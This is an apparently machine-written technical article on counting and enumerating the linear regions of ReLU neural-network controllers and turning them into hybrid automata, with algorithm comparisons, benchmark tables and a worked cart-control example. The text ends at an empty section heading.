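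The number of neurons that switch inside the domain is a better guide, because neurons that are always on or always off there create no boundaries. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) proves that if the boundaries of I neurons cross a convex neighbourhood, it contains at least I + 1 regions, under mild conditions that rule out coinciding boundaries. If those boundaries are flat there and in general position, it contains at most r(I, d). If the boundaries of only 20 of the 64 neurons in a four-input controller cross its operating domain, the upper limit falls from 679,121 regions to 6,196. For the 17-input controller, the limit is about a million with 20 switching neurons and 1,024 with ten. Measurements are needed to tell whether so few neurons switch in a locomotion controller.

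The states may also occupy fewer dimensions than the input space. If only two of the 17 inputs vary, the controller with 128 neurons in one layer has at most 8,257 regions in that two-dimensional slice. By the rank argument, the same limit holds if all 17 vary but the first layer responds to only two combinations of them. A straight line crosses at most 129 regions. Actual motion follows a curve through the full space, and the number of regions it passes through is a separate count.

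### What training does to the count

Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions by giving networks tasks that reward having many. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for points in the plane. The estimate for such a network is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose with the number of points, but only by a small factor, until the task became too hard for the network to learn.

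Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, examined the hard end of this range in more detail. Using the same architecture, they scattered 200 to 10,000 randomly labeled points over a square and counted every region inside it during training. They averaged the figures over five runs.

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
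| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

Before training, the square contained about a quarter of the 4,608 regions that the estimate gives for the whole plane, presumably because the others lay outside it. During training, the count rose by a factor of up to 3.7 on the easier tasks and fell by a factor of 28 on the hardest, where the network failed to form a useful boundary between the two labels. The low count in this experiment was therefore a sign of failure, so an engineer who finds very few regions in a trained controller should check that it has learned its task before treating the short list of candidate modes as an advantage.

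How far the number of regions falls depends on how the network is trained. Qi and colleagues' standard set-up left 452 regions after training on 5,000 points for 10,000 epochs. A different initialisation left 579, and a different optimiser left 962. All three counts are below the starting level. With three inputs, the same architecture began with about 12,657 regions in a cube, roughly eleven times as many as in the square. After 100 epochs, it had 12,209 regions when trained on 10,000 random points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. Those runs were short, so the counts may not have settled.

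Another experiment by Qi and colleagues is closer to the question of modes, because the right number of pieces was known in advance. They trained networks with three layers of equal size to copy functions of one input made of 4 to 32 straight pieces. A handful of neurons is enough in principle for any of these functions, but the smallest network that copied a four-piece function to within 0.02 in at least two out of three runs had 108 neurons. For 16 pieces, the smallest had 144, and for 24 or 32 pieces no network met this standard, even with 192. If a network of 108 neurons has the typical number of boundaries along a line, it has around a hundred regions for a function with four pieces, and most of them would be by-products of training that the task didn't require.

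Changing the training objective can also leave the same encoder with several times fewer regions, with only a modest loss of accuracy. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* compares networks that learn from labels with networks that learn from unlabelled images, for instance by giving similar internal codes to two altered copies of one picture. It counts regions on a plane through three images from different classes. On pictures of clothing, a standard classifier had 78,178 regions and was 80% accurate, while SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, had 8,080 and was 76% accurate. On handwritten digits, the classifier had 12,817 regions and was 88% accurate, while SimCLR had 4,297 and was 84% accurate.

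Training can also be designed to change the number of regions. Wei and colleagues add a penalty early in training that keeps each neuron's z small at the training points. This pulls the boundaries towards the data, and in their tests on small artificial datasets it increased the number of regions and improved performance. Someone who wanted a short list of modes would instead try to push boundaries away from the states that the machine visits.

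All these networks are classifiers or curve fitters, and most of the counts are for two or three dimensions. These results make it plausible that successful training changes a controller's region count by a modest factor. A factor of four in either direction makes no practical difference to an estimate of 7 × 10^20 regions.

### Counting exactly

Stargalla and colleagues prove that no program can quickly compute the exact number of regions for every controller, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong, so estimates still matter. For one hidden layer, exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region. It is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, such as a large logic problem. Even a good approximation might be out of reach for one layer, because a fast method for finding one would settle old open questions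 about counting the pieces of hyperplane arrangements.

The hardness result is consistent with the formula r(N, d) being quick to evaluate. The formula is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, while the hardness result covers every network, including those with many parallel or coinciding boundaries. Inside a bounded domain, the formula gives only an upper limit, because the exact count depends on which boundaries cross within the domain.

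Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. When regions depend only on the function, the question is whether the network computes anything other than a single affine law. Counting by activation pattern makes the question trivial, since one working neuron in the first layer creates two regions. With one hidden layer the question is easy, because a program can run the test for empty boundaries on each boundary. In a deeper network, cancellation can depend on combinations of neurons in different layers. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can approximate the count of a deep network even to within an exponential factor. For three of the definitions, a program can find the exact number with a moderate amount of memory, though perhaps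 not in a reasonable time.

These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, but not whether ordinary training produces such networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster algorithms for networks trained by gradient descent, since those networks seem to have comparatively few regions. If the number of inputs is fixed and small, a one-layer network has only polynomially many regions, and known algorithms can visit them all in polynomial time. This is feasible for a controller with two or three inputs and a few dozen neurons. With 17 inputs, there would be far too many regions to list, even if they could be counted quickly.

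## How are the regions of a given controller listed?

A complete list gives every region's activation pattern, the inequalities that bound it, and its gain matrix and offset. Testing all 2^N patterns would produce this list, but is impractical even for 64 neurons. The exact algorithms instead divide the input space step by step, or start in one region and move to its neighbours. Nearly all of them depend on linear programming, a fast standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, or for showing that no point satisfies them.

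Most programs also restrict the search to a box. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) lets each input range from −10 to 10. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives two reasons for such limits: a network may extrapolate badly outside its training data, and many applications concern only a small part of the input space.

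### Splitting neuron by neuron

Robinson and colleagues begin with the whole input space as a single piece and take the first layer's neurons one at a time. For each piece, they use a linear program to check for a point where the neuron's z is zero. If there is one, the neuron's boundary crosses the piece, so they make two copies of the piece's inequalities, adding z ≥ 0 to one and z ≤ 0 to the other. If not, the neuron is on or off throughout the piece, which stays whole. After the last neuron of the layer, each piece has its own affine formula for the layer's output. They substitute this formula into the next layer, whose boundaries are then flat within the piece, and continue splitting.

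In the original cart controller, the first neuron cuts the plane at s = −1. The second neuron's boundary, s = 1, misses one half and cuts the other, which leaves the three regions. The program never generates the impossible pattern 01. For the padded six-neuron controller, it makes 19 tests instead of checking 64 patterns, if it ignores boundaries that only touch a piece.

The program stores the current pieces with their inequalities and formulas. Robinson and colleagues also keep the larger pieces from earlier steps in a tree, because a boundary that does not cross a large piece cannot cross any piece cut from it. In their tests, the running time was roughly proportional to the number of regions. Extra inputs make each linear program larger, but this had little effect on the time per region, so the running time depends mainly on the number of linear programs. Their largest network had 31,835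 regions, which a desktop computer with six cores listed in about a minute. Because the pieces can be processed separately, six cores were almost six times as fast as one. *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) also reports measured running times proportional to the number of regions.

The result of an interrupted run depends on the order of the work. Robinson and colleagues process each layer over the whole input space before starting the next, so an early stop produces an exact division of that space by the first few layers, but no finished control law. The 2026 energy comparison searches depth-first, following one piece through all the neurons before returning to the others, so if it is stopped early, it has finished regions in one part of the box and nothing in the rest.

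The result can also be a decision tree. Logemann and Veith's *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* gives one for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Each node of the tree tests whether one neuron's z is positive, and each leaf holds a local law. Linear programs prune the branches that no input can reach.

### Composing whole layers

García Soto and Prabhakar treat each layer as a separate function. Their program splits the layer's own input space neuron by neuron, which gives a list of pieces with one formula each, and then combines the lists two at a time. Suppose that a piece P of the earlier layer has the formula Ax + b, and a piece Q of the later layer has the formula Cy + d. The combined piece consists of the points x in P for which Ax + b lies in Q. Its formula is

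C(Ax + b) + d = CAx + (Cb + d).

The program does this for every pair of pieces and discards the empty results.

Their worked example has two inputs and two layers of two neurons, with all biases zero. The first layer computes

z1 = ReLU(0.7·x1 − 0.7·x2) and z2 = ReLU(0.7·x1 + 0.7·x2),

and the second computes

ReLU(0.86·z1 − 0.5·z2) and ReLU(0.5·z1 + 0.86·z2).

Each layer has four pieces, so there are 16 pairs. But z1 and z2 are never negative, so 0.5·z1 + 0.86·z2 can't be negative either, and this alone rules out eight pairs. Only five of the 16 fill an area.

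The order of the combinations doesn't affect the result, but some orders can save time. With four layers, one processor can combine layers 1 and 2 while another combines layers 3 and 4. If retraining then changes only layer 4, the program has to redo only two of the three combinations. If it had started with layers 3 and 4, then added layer 2, and then layer 1, it would have to redo all three.

García Soto and Prabhakar measured the running time on randomly generated networks.

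| Layers | Neurons in widest layer | Upper bound on regions | Regions found | Time to split the layers | Time to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 0.0005 s | 0.004 s |
| 3 | 6 | 2,048 | 13 | 0.002 s | 0.03 s |
| 4 | 8 | 1.05 × 10^6 | 205 | 0.019 s | 12.3 s |
| 5 | 7 | 8.39 × 10^6 | 10 | 0.015 s | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 7 | 3.36 × 10^7 | 6,519 | 0.021 s | 18.1 s |
| 5 | 7 | 2.68 × 10^8 | 12,787 | 0.022 s | 138 s |

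The bound is a poor guide to the number of regions. The network with 10 regions has a bound eight times as high as that of the network with 205. Combining the layers takes almost all the time. The table only loosely supports García Soto and Prabhakar's conclusion that the time grows with the number of regions, since 205 regions took 12.3 seconds and 6,519 took 18.1. This is probably because the program has to work through every pair of pieces, including those that turn out to be empty.

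The number of pairs also limits the method to narrow layers. The program splits each later layer on its own, before computing which inputs the earlier layers can supply. A layer with at least as many inputs as neurons normally has every possible pattern, so ten neurons fed by ten others have 1,024 pieces. In a controller with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, the first layer has up to 56 pieces, which makes up to 57,344 pairs for a network that may have fewer than 200 regions. With two layers of 64 neurons, the second layer's list alone would have 1.8 × 10^19 entries. Robinson and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting each later layer only inside the pieces from the earlier layers.

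The program stores a list for each layer and each combination. If it is interrupted, the stored lists still describe parts of the network exactly and can be reused. But no list contains a law for the whole controller until the last combination has begun.

### Crossing from one region to the next

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) lists a controller's regions by starting from a single state and working outwards, much as some algorithms for explicit model predictive control do. The method has four steps.

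1. Evaluate the network at a state inside some region and record the activation pattern. The pattern gives the local law and one inequality for each neuron.
2. Find the inequalities that form the region's faces. For each inequality a·x ≤ b, a linear program finds the largest value of a·x that the other inequalities allow. If this value is at most b, the inequality is redundant and the program drops it.
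3. For each remaining face, work out the activation pattern on the other side.
4. Put every new pattern on a waiting list, take the next one from it, and repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The third step can require more than flipping one digit. Vincent and Schwager prove that only neurons whose boundaries coincide with the face can switch state. A switch in an early layer can affect later layers, so the program recomputes these neurons in order, from the first layer to the last.

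In the padded cart controller, one neuron switches on and another switches off at s = 0, so the pattern changes from 100101 to 101001. The search in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* flips one digit at a time, but here a single flip leads to a pattern that occurs only on the line s = 0 or to one that doesn't occur at all. A program that accepts only full-dimensional regions would therefore stop at this line and miss every state beyond it. Accepting flat sets as well could get the program across the line, but would add those sets to the list.

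The march eventually reaches every region, because faces connect them all. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove this for the boundaries of one layer inside a convex piece. They draw a straight line between any two regions and, if necessary, move its end slightly so that it crosses only one boundary at a time. The regions along the line then form a chain of neighbours.

To continue listing regions, the program only has to keep in memory the patterns it has already found. It can write the inequalities and laws to disk. For a network with 300 neurons, a pattern takes about 38 bytes, so a million patterns take about 38 megabytes. The program spends most of its running time finding the faces, which can require one linear program per neuron in every region. A shortcut based on bounding boxes identified up to 90% of the redundant inequalities in advance.

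Vincent and Schwager found 166 regions in a random network with two inputs, two outputs and two layers of ten neurons, compared with the 200 given by the rule of thumb N^d/d!. They write that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have 10^5 to 10^6 regions in a given set of inputs. Their largest example, a model of a taxiing aircraft and its controller, had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list.

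If marching stops early, it leaves a connected set of finished regions around the starting state and a waiting list from which to resume. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) uses a similar method and labels each stored pattern to show whether the program has found all its neighbours. Depth-first splitting also produces finished regions along the way, so Vincent and Schwager slightly overstate the problem when they say that layer-by-layer methods leave no usable result if they stop early. But with marching, an engineer can choose where the finished regions will be, for instance around the machine's normal operating point. Marching also records which regions share a face, which an automaton needs for its transitions.

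### How far the newer tools scale

AffineLens combines splitting with marching. Inside each region of the earlier layers, it uses linear programs to find the neurons of the next layer whose boundaries cross that region. It then marches through the subregions that these boundaries create and repeats the process one layer deeper. It can also handle convolutions, pooling and residual connections.

Wei and colleagues counted regions in trained networks with every input between −1 and 1. For one layer of 64 neurons, the count rose from 742 with two inputs to 15,800 with three, 188,312 with four and 2,149,855 with five. The last figure is about a quarter of r(64, 5), the maximum for the whole input space. Their network with the most regions had four inputs and four layers of 32 neurons. Its 2,294,901 regions were about a fifth of the estimate N^d/d!.

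Exact listing can handle up to a few million regions on a well-equipped server. Wei and colleagues warn that wide networks, deep networks and networks with many inputs need a lot of computation, because of the number of regions and the repeated linear programs. They counted all the regions only for networks with at most five inputs.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster tool that also crosses faces to list regions. The tool can process different parts of the network's layered structure in parallel without a shared waiting list, and it listed regions over 150 times faster than competing programs. The networks it analyses are Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a machine settles, but the listing method applies to ReLU networks in general.

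Going from four inputs to five multiplied the number of regions for 64 neurons by 11. At that rate, a 150-fold speed-up makes room for only about two more inputs. Listing the regions of a locomotion controller with 17 inputs is still far from feasible.

### Sampling and two-dimensional slices

Sampling is the simplest alternative. A program draws random states, evaluates the network at each and collects the distinct activation patterns. Each pattern found belongs to a real region and determines the exact control law there. But the number of regions missed remains unknown.

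*Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) compares an exact splitting algorithm with sampling given the same computing time. For random layers of 128 neurons, sampling found all 127 regions with two inputs, 77% of 4,271 with four, and 35% of 386,566 with eight. These totals are much smaller than r(128, d), presumably because the search covered only a small part of the input space. Robinson and colleagues had published an exact method for deep networks in 2019, although Balestriero and LeCun call theirs the first.

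Random sampling can easily miss small regions. If a region takes up a fraction v of the volume, n random states all miss it with probability (1 − v)^n, which is about e^(−nv) when v is small. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 3/v states. For a region that spans a tenth of the range of each input, that is about 300 states with two inputs, but 300 million with eight. Balestriero and LeCun conclude that uniform sampling works well for anyone interested only in large regions. That may be enough for a rough overview of a controller, but small regions can also be important, since a machine may spend most of its time in a very small region around its target.

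An engineer can list the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the state space, but the slice covers very little of that space. It consists of the states p + αq + βr, where p is a chosen state and q and r are chosen directions. Substituting this expression into the first layer gives a network with two inputs, α and β, whose regions any exact algorithm can list.

The slice misses every region that the plane doesn't cross, and it can misrepresent the regions it does cross. A region may look small because the plane only clips its corner, and two regions that share a face may appear far apart if that face lies outside the plane. The machine being controlled also rarely stays in the plane. If a slice varies two joint angles of a walking robot and holds all the speeds fixed, the robot will probably leave it at the next time step. A slice is therefore useful for picturing the boundaries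 but can't supply the transitions between modes.

### Thin regions, solver tolerances and neurons that never switch

The algorithms are exact in theory, but most programs use rounded numbers. A linear programming solver typically accepts a point that violates an inequality slightly, often by around 10^−6. It may therefore treat an empty region as nonempty or a very thin one as flat.

Logemann and Veith use a test that makes the difference measurable. For a region with inequalities a_i·x ≤ b_i, a linear program finds the largest t, up to a limit of 1, for which some point x satisfies

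a_i·x + t ≤ b_i

for every i. If t is positive, the region is full-dimensional. If t is zero, the region is flat, and if t is negative, it is empty. When the program scales every a_i to length 1, a positive t is also the radius of a ball that fits inside the region. A result of 10^−7 from a solver with a tolerance of 10^−6 could still mean any of the three, so the programmer has to choose a threshold below which the program discards a region.

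Some regions are very thin. Robinson and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons to imitate a pendulum, and many of its 116 regions were small gaps between closely packed boundaries that contributed little to the shape of the output. Some regions in Vincent and Schwager's aircraft example were too small to plot. Leaving out such a region usually has little effect on a simulation, because the command is continuous and can't change much across a tiny gap unless the gain is very high. A proof that covers all states must still include these regions.

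When a march discards a region, it can also miss other regions beyond it. Suppose the padded cart controller's boundary from ReLU(−s) moves from s = 0 to s = 10^−9. A march that starts at negative s reaches the strip between 0 and 10^−9, discards it as flat and never reaches the regions on the other side. Splitting would lose only the strip. In most networks the boundaries cross, so a march can usually go around a thin region, but the cart controller's boundaries are all parallel.

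Vincent and Schwager require the starting state to lie in the interior of a region. This rules out the padded cart controller's target, which lies on a boundary, even though the target is the obvious starting state for a controller.

Other problems arise when boundaries coincide or meet at one point. When two neurons share a boundary, each inequality makes the other redundant. A program that tests each inequality against all the rest would drop both and never cross that face, so Vincent and Schwager say it is critical to remove duplicates first. Yarbrough and colleagues note that most listing programs assume that no more boundaries meet at a point than there are inputs. Networks without biases break this assumption because all the first layer's boundaries pass through the origin. Such networks do occur in control. García Soto and Prabhakar, for instance, set the biases to zero in their stability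 example to make the origin an equilibrium.

A march may waste time if it retests the inequalities of neurons that never switch inside the operating domain. A program can find many of these neurons beforehand by computing the smallest and largest values of z over the domain. It can then delete those that are always off, but it has to keep the weights of the others in the local laws because neurons that are always on still contribute to the command.

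In a deeper layer, a neuron's z may be constant in one region and change sign in another. If all the neurons that feed it are off, its z equals its bias throughout the region. Its inequality then has a = 0, and a program that scales a to length 1 divides by zero. Vincent and Schwager handle this case separately. If the bias is also zero, z is zero throughout the region, and the neuron can be labeled either "on" or "off". This happens in García Soto and Prabhakar's example wherever both first-layer neurons are off. Unless the program has a fixed rule, such as counting zero as off, it can list the same region several times under different patterns.

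Random sampling is a quick way to check a finished list. If 10,000 random states from the domain all have patterns on the list, any missing regions very probably take up less than 0.03% of its volume in total. The check would reveal a march that had stopped halfway across the domain, but it is unlikely to find a missing sliver.

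## How do the regions become a hybrid automaton?

A finished list of regions gives the controller's command at every state, but it doesn't describe how the machine moves from one region to the next. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) gives a complete method for turning a ReLU network into a hybrid automaton. The network in that paper models a machine's dynamics, so for each state x it outputs ẋ, the rate at which the state changes. To use the method on a network that acts as a controller, an engineer has to add the equations of the plant.

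### From patterns to modes

Abate and colleagues start with a nonlinear model ẋ = f(x) that is hard to analyse directly. They train a ReLU network N to imitate f, and a solver then proves that the error is at most ε everywhere in a chosen domain. They then analyse the system

ẋ = N(x) + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ ε,

where e can be any disturbance up to that size. Every motion of the original model is also a possible motion of this system, so a proof that the system is safe covers the original too. A failed proof is less informative, because the unsafe motion might be one that only the system with the disturbance can make.

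Each activation pattern that occurs in the domain becomes one mode. Abate and colleagues find these patterns by splitting the domain neuron by neuron, and they keep a pattern if its polyhedron contains at least one point. When boundaries coincide, as in the padded cart controller, this test also keeps patterns whose polyhedra are flat.

The invariant of a mode is the polyhedron of states that have its pattern, cut off at the limits of the domain.

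The network's weights give the dynamics. Suppose there are k hidden layers with weights W_1 to W_k and biases b_1 to b_k, and an output layer with W_(k+1) and b_(k+1). Let D_l be the matrix with the pattern's digits for layer l on its diagonal. In the mode with pattern p, the state follows

ẋ = A_p·x + b_p + e,

A_p = W_(k+1)·D_k·W_k · … · D_1·W_1.

Every bias passes through the layers that come after it, and b_p is the sum of the results. With two hidden layers, for example,

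b_p = b_3 + W_3·D_2·b_2 + W_3·D_2·W_2·D_1·b_1.

A transition between two modes requires a shared face and dynamics that carry the state through it. If c is a vector perpendicular to the face and pointing out of the current polyhedron, the state can leave wherever c·ẋ is positive. In practice, Abate and colleagues use a quicker test that allows a transition whenever two polyhedra share at least a vertex. The guard is the invariant of the destination mode. The state must satisfy the old invariant until it switches, so it can switch only where the two polyhedra meet. The quicker test may add unnecessary transitions, but these don't lead to false motions, because the state can't spend any time in a new mode whose dynamics point straight back out.

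### Six benchmark automata

Abate and colleagues built automata for six nonlinear models and passed them to SpaceEx, a program that computes which states a hybrid automaton with affine dynamics can reach. They compared the results with those of Flow*, an established program that works on the nonlinear equations directly. Each task was to prove that the model avoids a set of bad states for 1 to 2 units of time.

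| Model | State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Modes | Total time | Time spent in SpaceEx | Flow* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | 0.05 s | no result |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 12 | 308 s | 3.3 s | failed after 1,034 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | 5.5 s | no result |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 0.5 s | 62 s |
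| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 32 | 59 s | 5.1 s | no result |

The automata gave a proof in all six cases and Flow* in two. Flow* relies on derivatives, and the three models for which it gave no result contain square or cube roots, whose slope becomes infinite at zero.

Training the network and certifying its error took most of the time. A controller's weights are already known and its local laws are exact, so neither step is necessary when the plant is affine. That leaves listing the regions, building the automaton and the final check, which took at most 5.5 seconds here.

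These automata are very small, though. The jet engine's network has 26 neurons and two inputs, so the estimate N^d/d! gives 338 regions in the whole plane. Only eight of its regions occur in the small square that Abate and colleagues examined. They report that tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than about a hundred modes, so six to 32 modes is well within that range.

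### Adding the plant

Suppose that the plant is affine, so that ẋ = Ax + Bu + c, and that the controller's law in region i is u = K_i·x + d_i. (K_i is the gain matrix that García Soto and Prabhakar call C_i.) The formulas for A_p and b_p, applied to the controller's weights, give K_i and d_i. Substituting the law into the plant gives

ẋ = (A + B·K_i)x + (B·d_i + c).

This equation describes the closed loop in mode i. Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023) derive it for a linear plant (c = 0) in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*. The invariants are the controller's regions, because an affine plant adds no boundaries.

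The closed loop can also be written as a single ReLU network. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) treats piecewise linear closed-loop dynamics and ReLU networks as equivalent. To convert the loop, an engineer can carry each state variable through each hidden layer on a neuron whose bias is large enough to keep it on throughout the domain, so it adds no boundaries there. The method of Abate and colleagues then applies unchanged, and ε is zero.

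However, the modes mean different things in the two cases. The steam governor's automaton changes mode where the trained model of the physics switches from one linear function to another, while a controller's automaton changes mode where the command does, which is closer to what an operator would want to know.

A controller often has inputs other than the state. In *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies with Guarantees*, Drgoňa, Tuor and Vrabie (2022) train networks that also receive the upcoming reference values (the targets that the machine should follow) and the current limits on states and commands. The regions then divide the joint space of states, references and limits, so the automaton needs all of these as variables. The mode can change while the machine stands still. Suppose the cart controller computes s from the distance to an adjustable target,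 and the cart is at rest at its target with s = 0. If the target moves 4 units forward, s becomes −2 and the controller switches directly from proportional to full positive command.

### Continuous, discrete and sampled feedback

The equation for ẋ assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, but Abate and colleagues point out that neural network controllers act at discrete times. This difference in timing changes the automaton, so the table separates three versions. In the table, h is the time between samples and τ is a clock.

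| | Continuous feedback | Discrete time | Sampled, with the command held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | x | x | x, u and τ |
| Dynamics in mode i | ẋ = (A + B·K_i)x + B·d_i + c | none between steps | ẋ = Ax + Bu + c, u̇ = 0, τ̇ = 1 |
| Invariant | region i | region i | τ ≤ h |
| Guard for mode j | x is in region j | the next state is in region j | τ = h and x is in region j |
| Change at a transition | none | x takes its next value | u becomes K_j·x + d_j, and τ returns to 0 |

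With continuous feedback the state moves along an unbroken curve, so it can enter a region only from one that touches it.

In discrete time, the state jumps from x to x⁺ = (A + B·K_i)x + B·d_i + c, where A, B and c now describe a whole step instead of a rate of change. A transition from region i to region j exists if some x in region i has its x⁺ in region j, whether or not the regions touch. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so one linear program can check whether a given transition exists. But this check may be needed for every ordered pair of regions, including each region paired with itself.

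A sampled controller measures the state every h units of time and holds the command constant until the next measurement. The plant keeps moving between measurements, so the automaton must store the command and use a clock to trigger the next update. Region i is no longer an invariant of mode i, because the state can leave the region while the command computed there is still being applied. Mode i therefore means that the state was in region i at the last sample.

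For an affine plant, a discrete-time model can reproduce the sampled system exactly at the sampling instants, because the plant's response to a constant command has an exact formula. The model leaves out the motion between samples, so proving that the machine avoids an obstacle at every sample doesn't prove that it avoids the obstacle in between.

### The cart's automaton

The cart controller updates the acceleration once per unit of time, so it is a sampled controller. The equations for x1⁺ and x2⁺ are its discrete-time model. The automaton has three modes: 00 (full positive command), 10 (proportional command) and 11 (full negative command).

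In mode 10 the closed-loop matrix has the rows (0.75, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Its eigenvalues are 0.375 ± 0.331i, which have modulus 0.5. In suitable coordinates, each step turns the state about 41 degrees around the target and halves its distance to it. In the other two modes both eigenvalues are 1 and the velocity changes by 1 at every step, so the cart can't stay in either forever.

The next mode depends only on the next value of s. Since s = 0.5·x1 + x2, the plant's equations give

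s⁺ = s + 0.5·x2 + 1.25·u.

| Current mode | Invariant | Next value of s |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | s < −1 | s + 0.5·x2 + 1.25 |
| 10 | −1 ≤ s < 1 | 0.5·x2 − 0.25·s |
| 11 | s ≥ 1 | s + 0.5·x2 − 1.25 |

The automaton moves to 00 if the next value is below −1, to 11 if it is at least 1, and to 10 otherwise. Because s and x2 can vary independently, each mode can be followed by itself or by either of the others, which gives nine transitions.

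Two of these transitions skip the middle region. For example, the state with position 6.2 and velocity −2 has s = 1.1, so the command is −1 and the next state is position 3.7 and velocity −3. There s = −1.15, so the command changes to +1 without the controller using the proportional law in between. The guard for this transition is s ≥ 1 and s + 0.5·x2 < 0.25, which requires the cart to be moving towards the target faster than 1.5.

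This happens in ordinary runs. A cart that starts at rest 8.2 units from the target reaches position 6.2 and velocity −2 after two steps. It receives full negative command for three steps, then full positive command for three, and then settles under the proportional law. The same skip occurs from any starting position from 8 up to but not including 8.5. A cart that starts 10 units away receives one step of proportional command between the two extremes.

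The physical cart passes through the middle region during the skip. At time t after the sample, s equals 1.1 − 2t − 0.25t². It falls below 1 after 0.05 units of time and reaches −1 after 0.94, so the state is in the middle region for almost nine-tenths of the step while the command stays at −1. An operator watching a dial of the current value of s would wrongly conclude that the command was proportional during that time. To show the right mode, the dial has to hold the last sampled value.

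If the same controller acted continuously, it would have only four transitions, between 00 and 10 and between 10 and 11, in both directions. The rate of change of s would be 0.5·x2 + u. On the line s = 1 the command is −1, so the state enters the middle region where the velocity is below 2 and leaves it where the velocity is above 2. On the line s = −1 the command is +1, so the state enters the middle region where the velocity is above −2 and leaves it where the velocity is below −2. A cart could then get from one extreme command to the other only by passing through the middle region, where the proportional law applies.

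### How many neighbours a region has

With continuous feedback, the possible transitions depend on which regions share a face. Researchers represent these adjacencies as a graph, with a node for each region and an edge for each shared face. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) defines neighbours as regions that share a face and treats this as equivalent to their patterns differing in exactly one digit. The equivalence requires generic weights. It fails for the padded cart controller, where two digits change at some boundaries.

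*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for generic weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. A box in a regular d-dimensional grid also has 2d neighbours, two along each axis.

To see why, let R be the number of regions and F the number of shared faces. Each face belongs to two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R. It is therefore enough to show that F never exceeds d·R as we add the network's neurons one at a time, starting with the first layer.

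Suppose that the new neuron's boundary consists of P flat pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, so R grows by P. The P pieces are new faces. The boundary also cuts some old faces in two, and each of these cuts is a place where two pieces of the boundary join. The pieces themselves form a division of a space with d − 1 dimensions, so by the same argument in one dimension fewer there are at most (d − 1)·P joins. F therefore grows by at most P + (d − 1)·P = d·P, and the inequality still holds. (With one input, a boundary is a set of points, which have no joins.)

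Gaines and Bi also bound the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of faces that a shortest route between two regions must cross. In a network with one hidden layer, a straight line crosses each neuron's boundary at most once, so the diameter is at most the number of neurons. With two layers of m_1 and m_2 neurons, a route can cross each first-layer boundary at most once, passing through at most m_1 + 1 pieces. Within each piece it crosses each second-layer boundary at most once. The total is less than (m_1 + 1)(m_2 + 1), and each further layer adds another factor of the same form. The bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

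Both results were checked on trained networks by listing all the regions. These averages are for networks with two layers of 16 neurons, and the diameters are estimates.

| Inputs d | Regions | Average neighbours | Bound 2d | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 541 | 3.87 | 4 | 41.8 |
| 3 | 5,628 | 5.80 | 6 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 42,243 | 7.72 | 8 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 269,000 | 9.61 | 10 | 42.6 |

The number of regions grows by a factor of about 500 from two inputs to five, but the graph's diameter hardly changes and is far below the bound of 17 × 17 = 289. A controller with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 neurons may have 7 × 10^20 regions, but a route of fewer than 4,225 crossings connects any two of them. The machine may not be able to follow that route, because the graph doesn't include the dynamics.

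The bound on neighbours keeps the automaton for continuous feedback sparse. Each shared face allows at most one transition in each direction, so the network with four inputs has at most about 326,000 transitions, compared with 1.8 billion ordered pairs of regions. In discrete time this limit no longer applies, because any pair might have a transition. The vertex test of Abate and colleagues also allows more transitions than the shared-face limit. In a regular grid, a box shares a vertex with 3^d − 1 others, which is 8 in two dimensions and 242 in five. Their models had at most three variables, so the extra transitions added little work.

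Some regions can have many more neighbours than average. Gaines and Bi found that, in networks trained on house prices, handwritten digits and small photographs, the regions containing training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. If controllers behave similarly, the modes a machine uses most will have more exits than a typical mode.

### Why the command does not jump at a boundary

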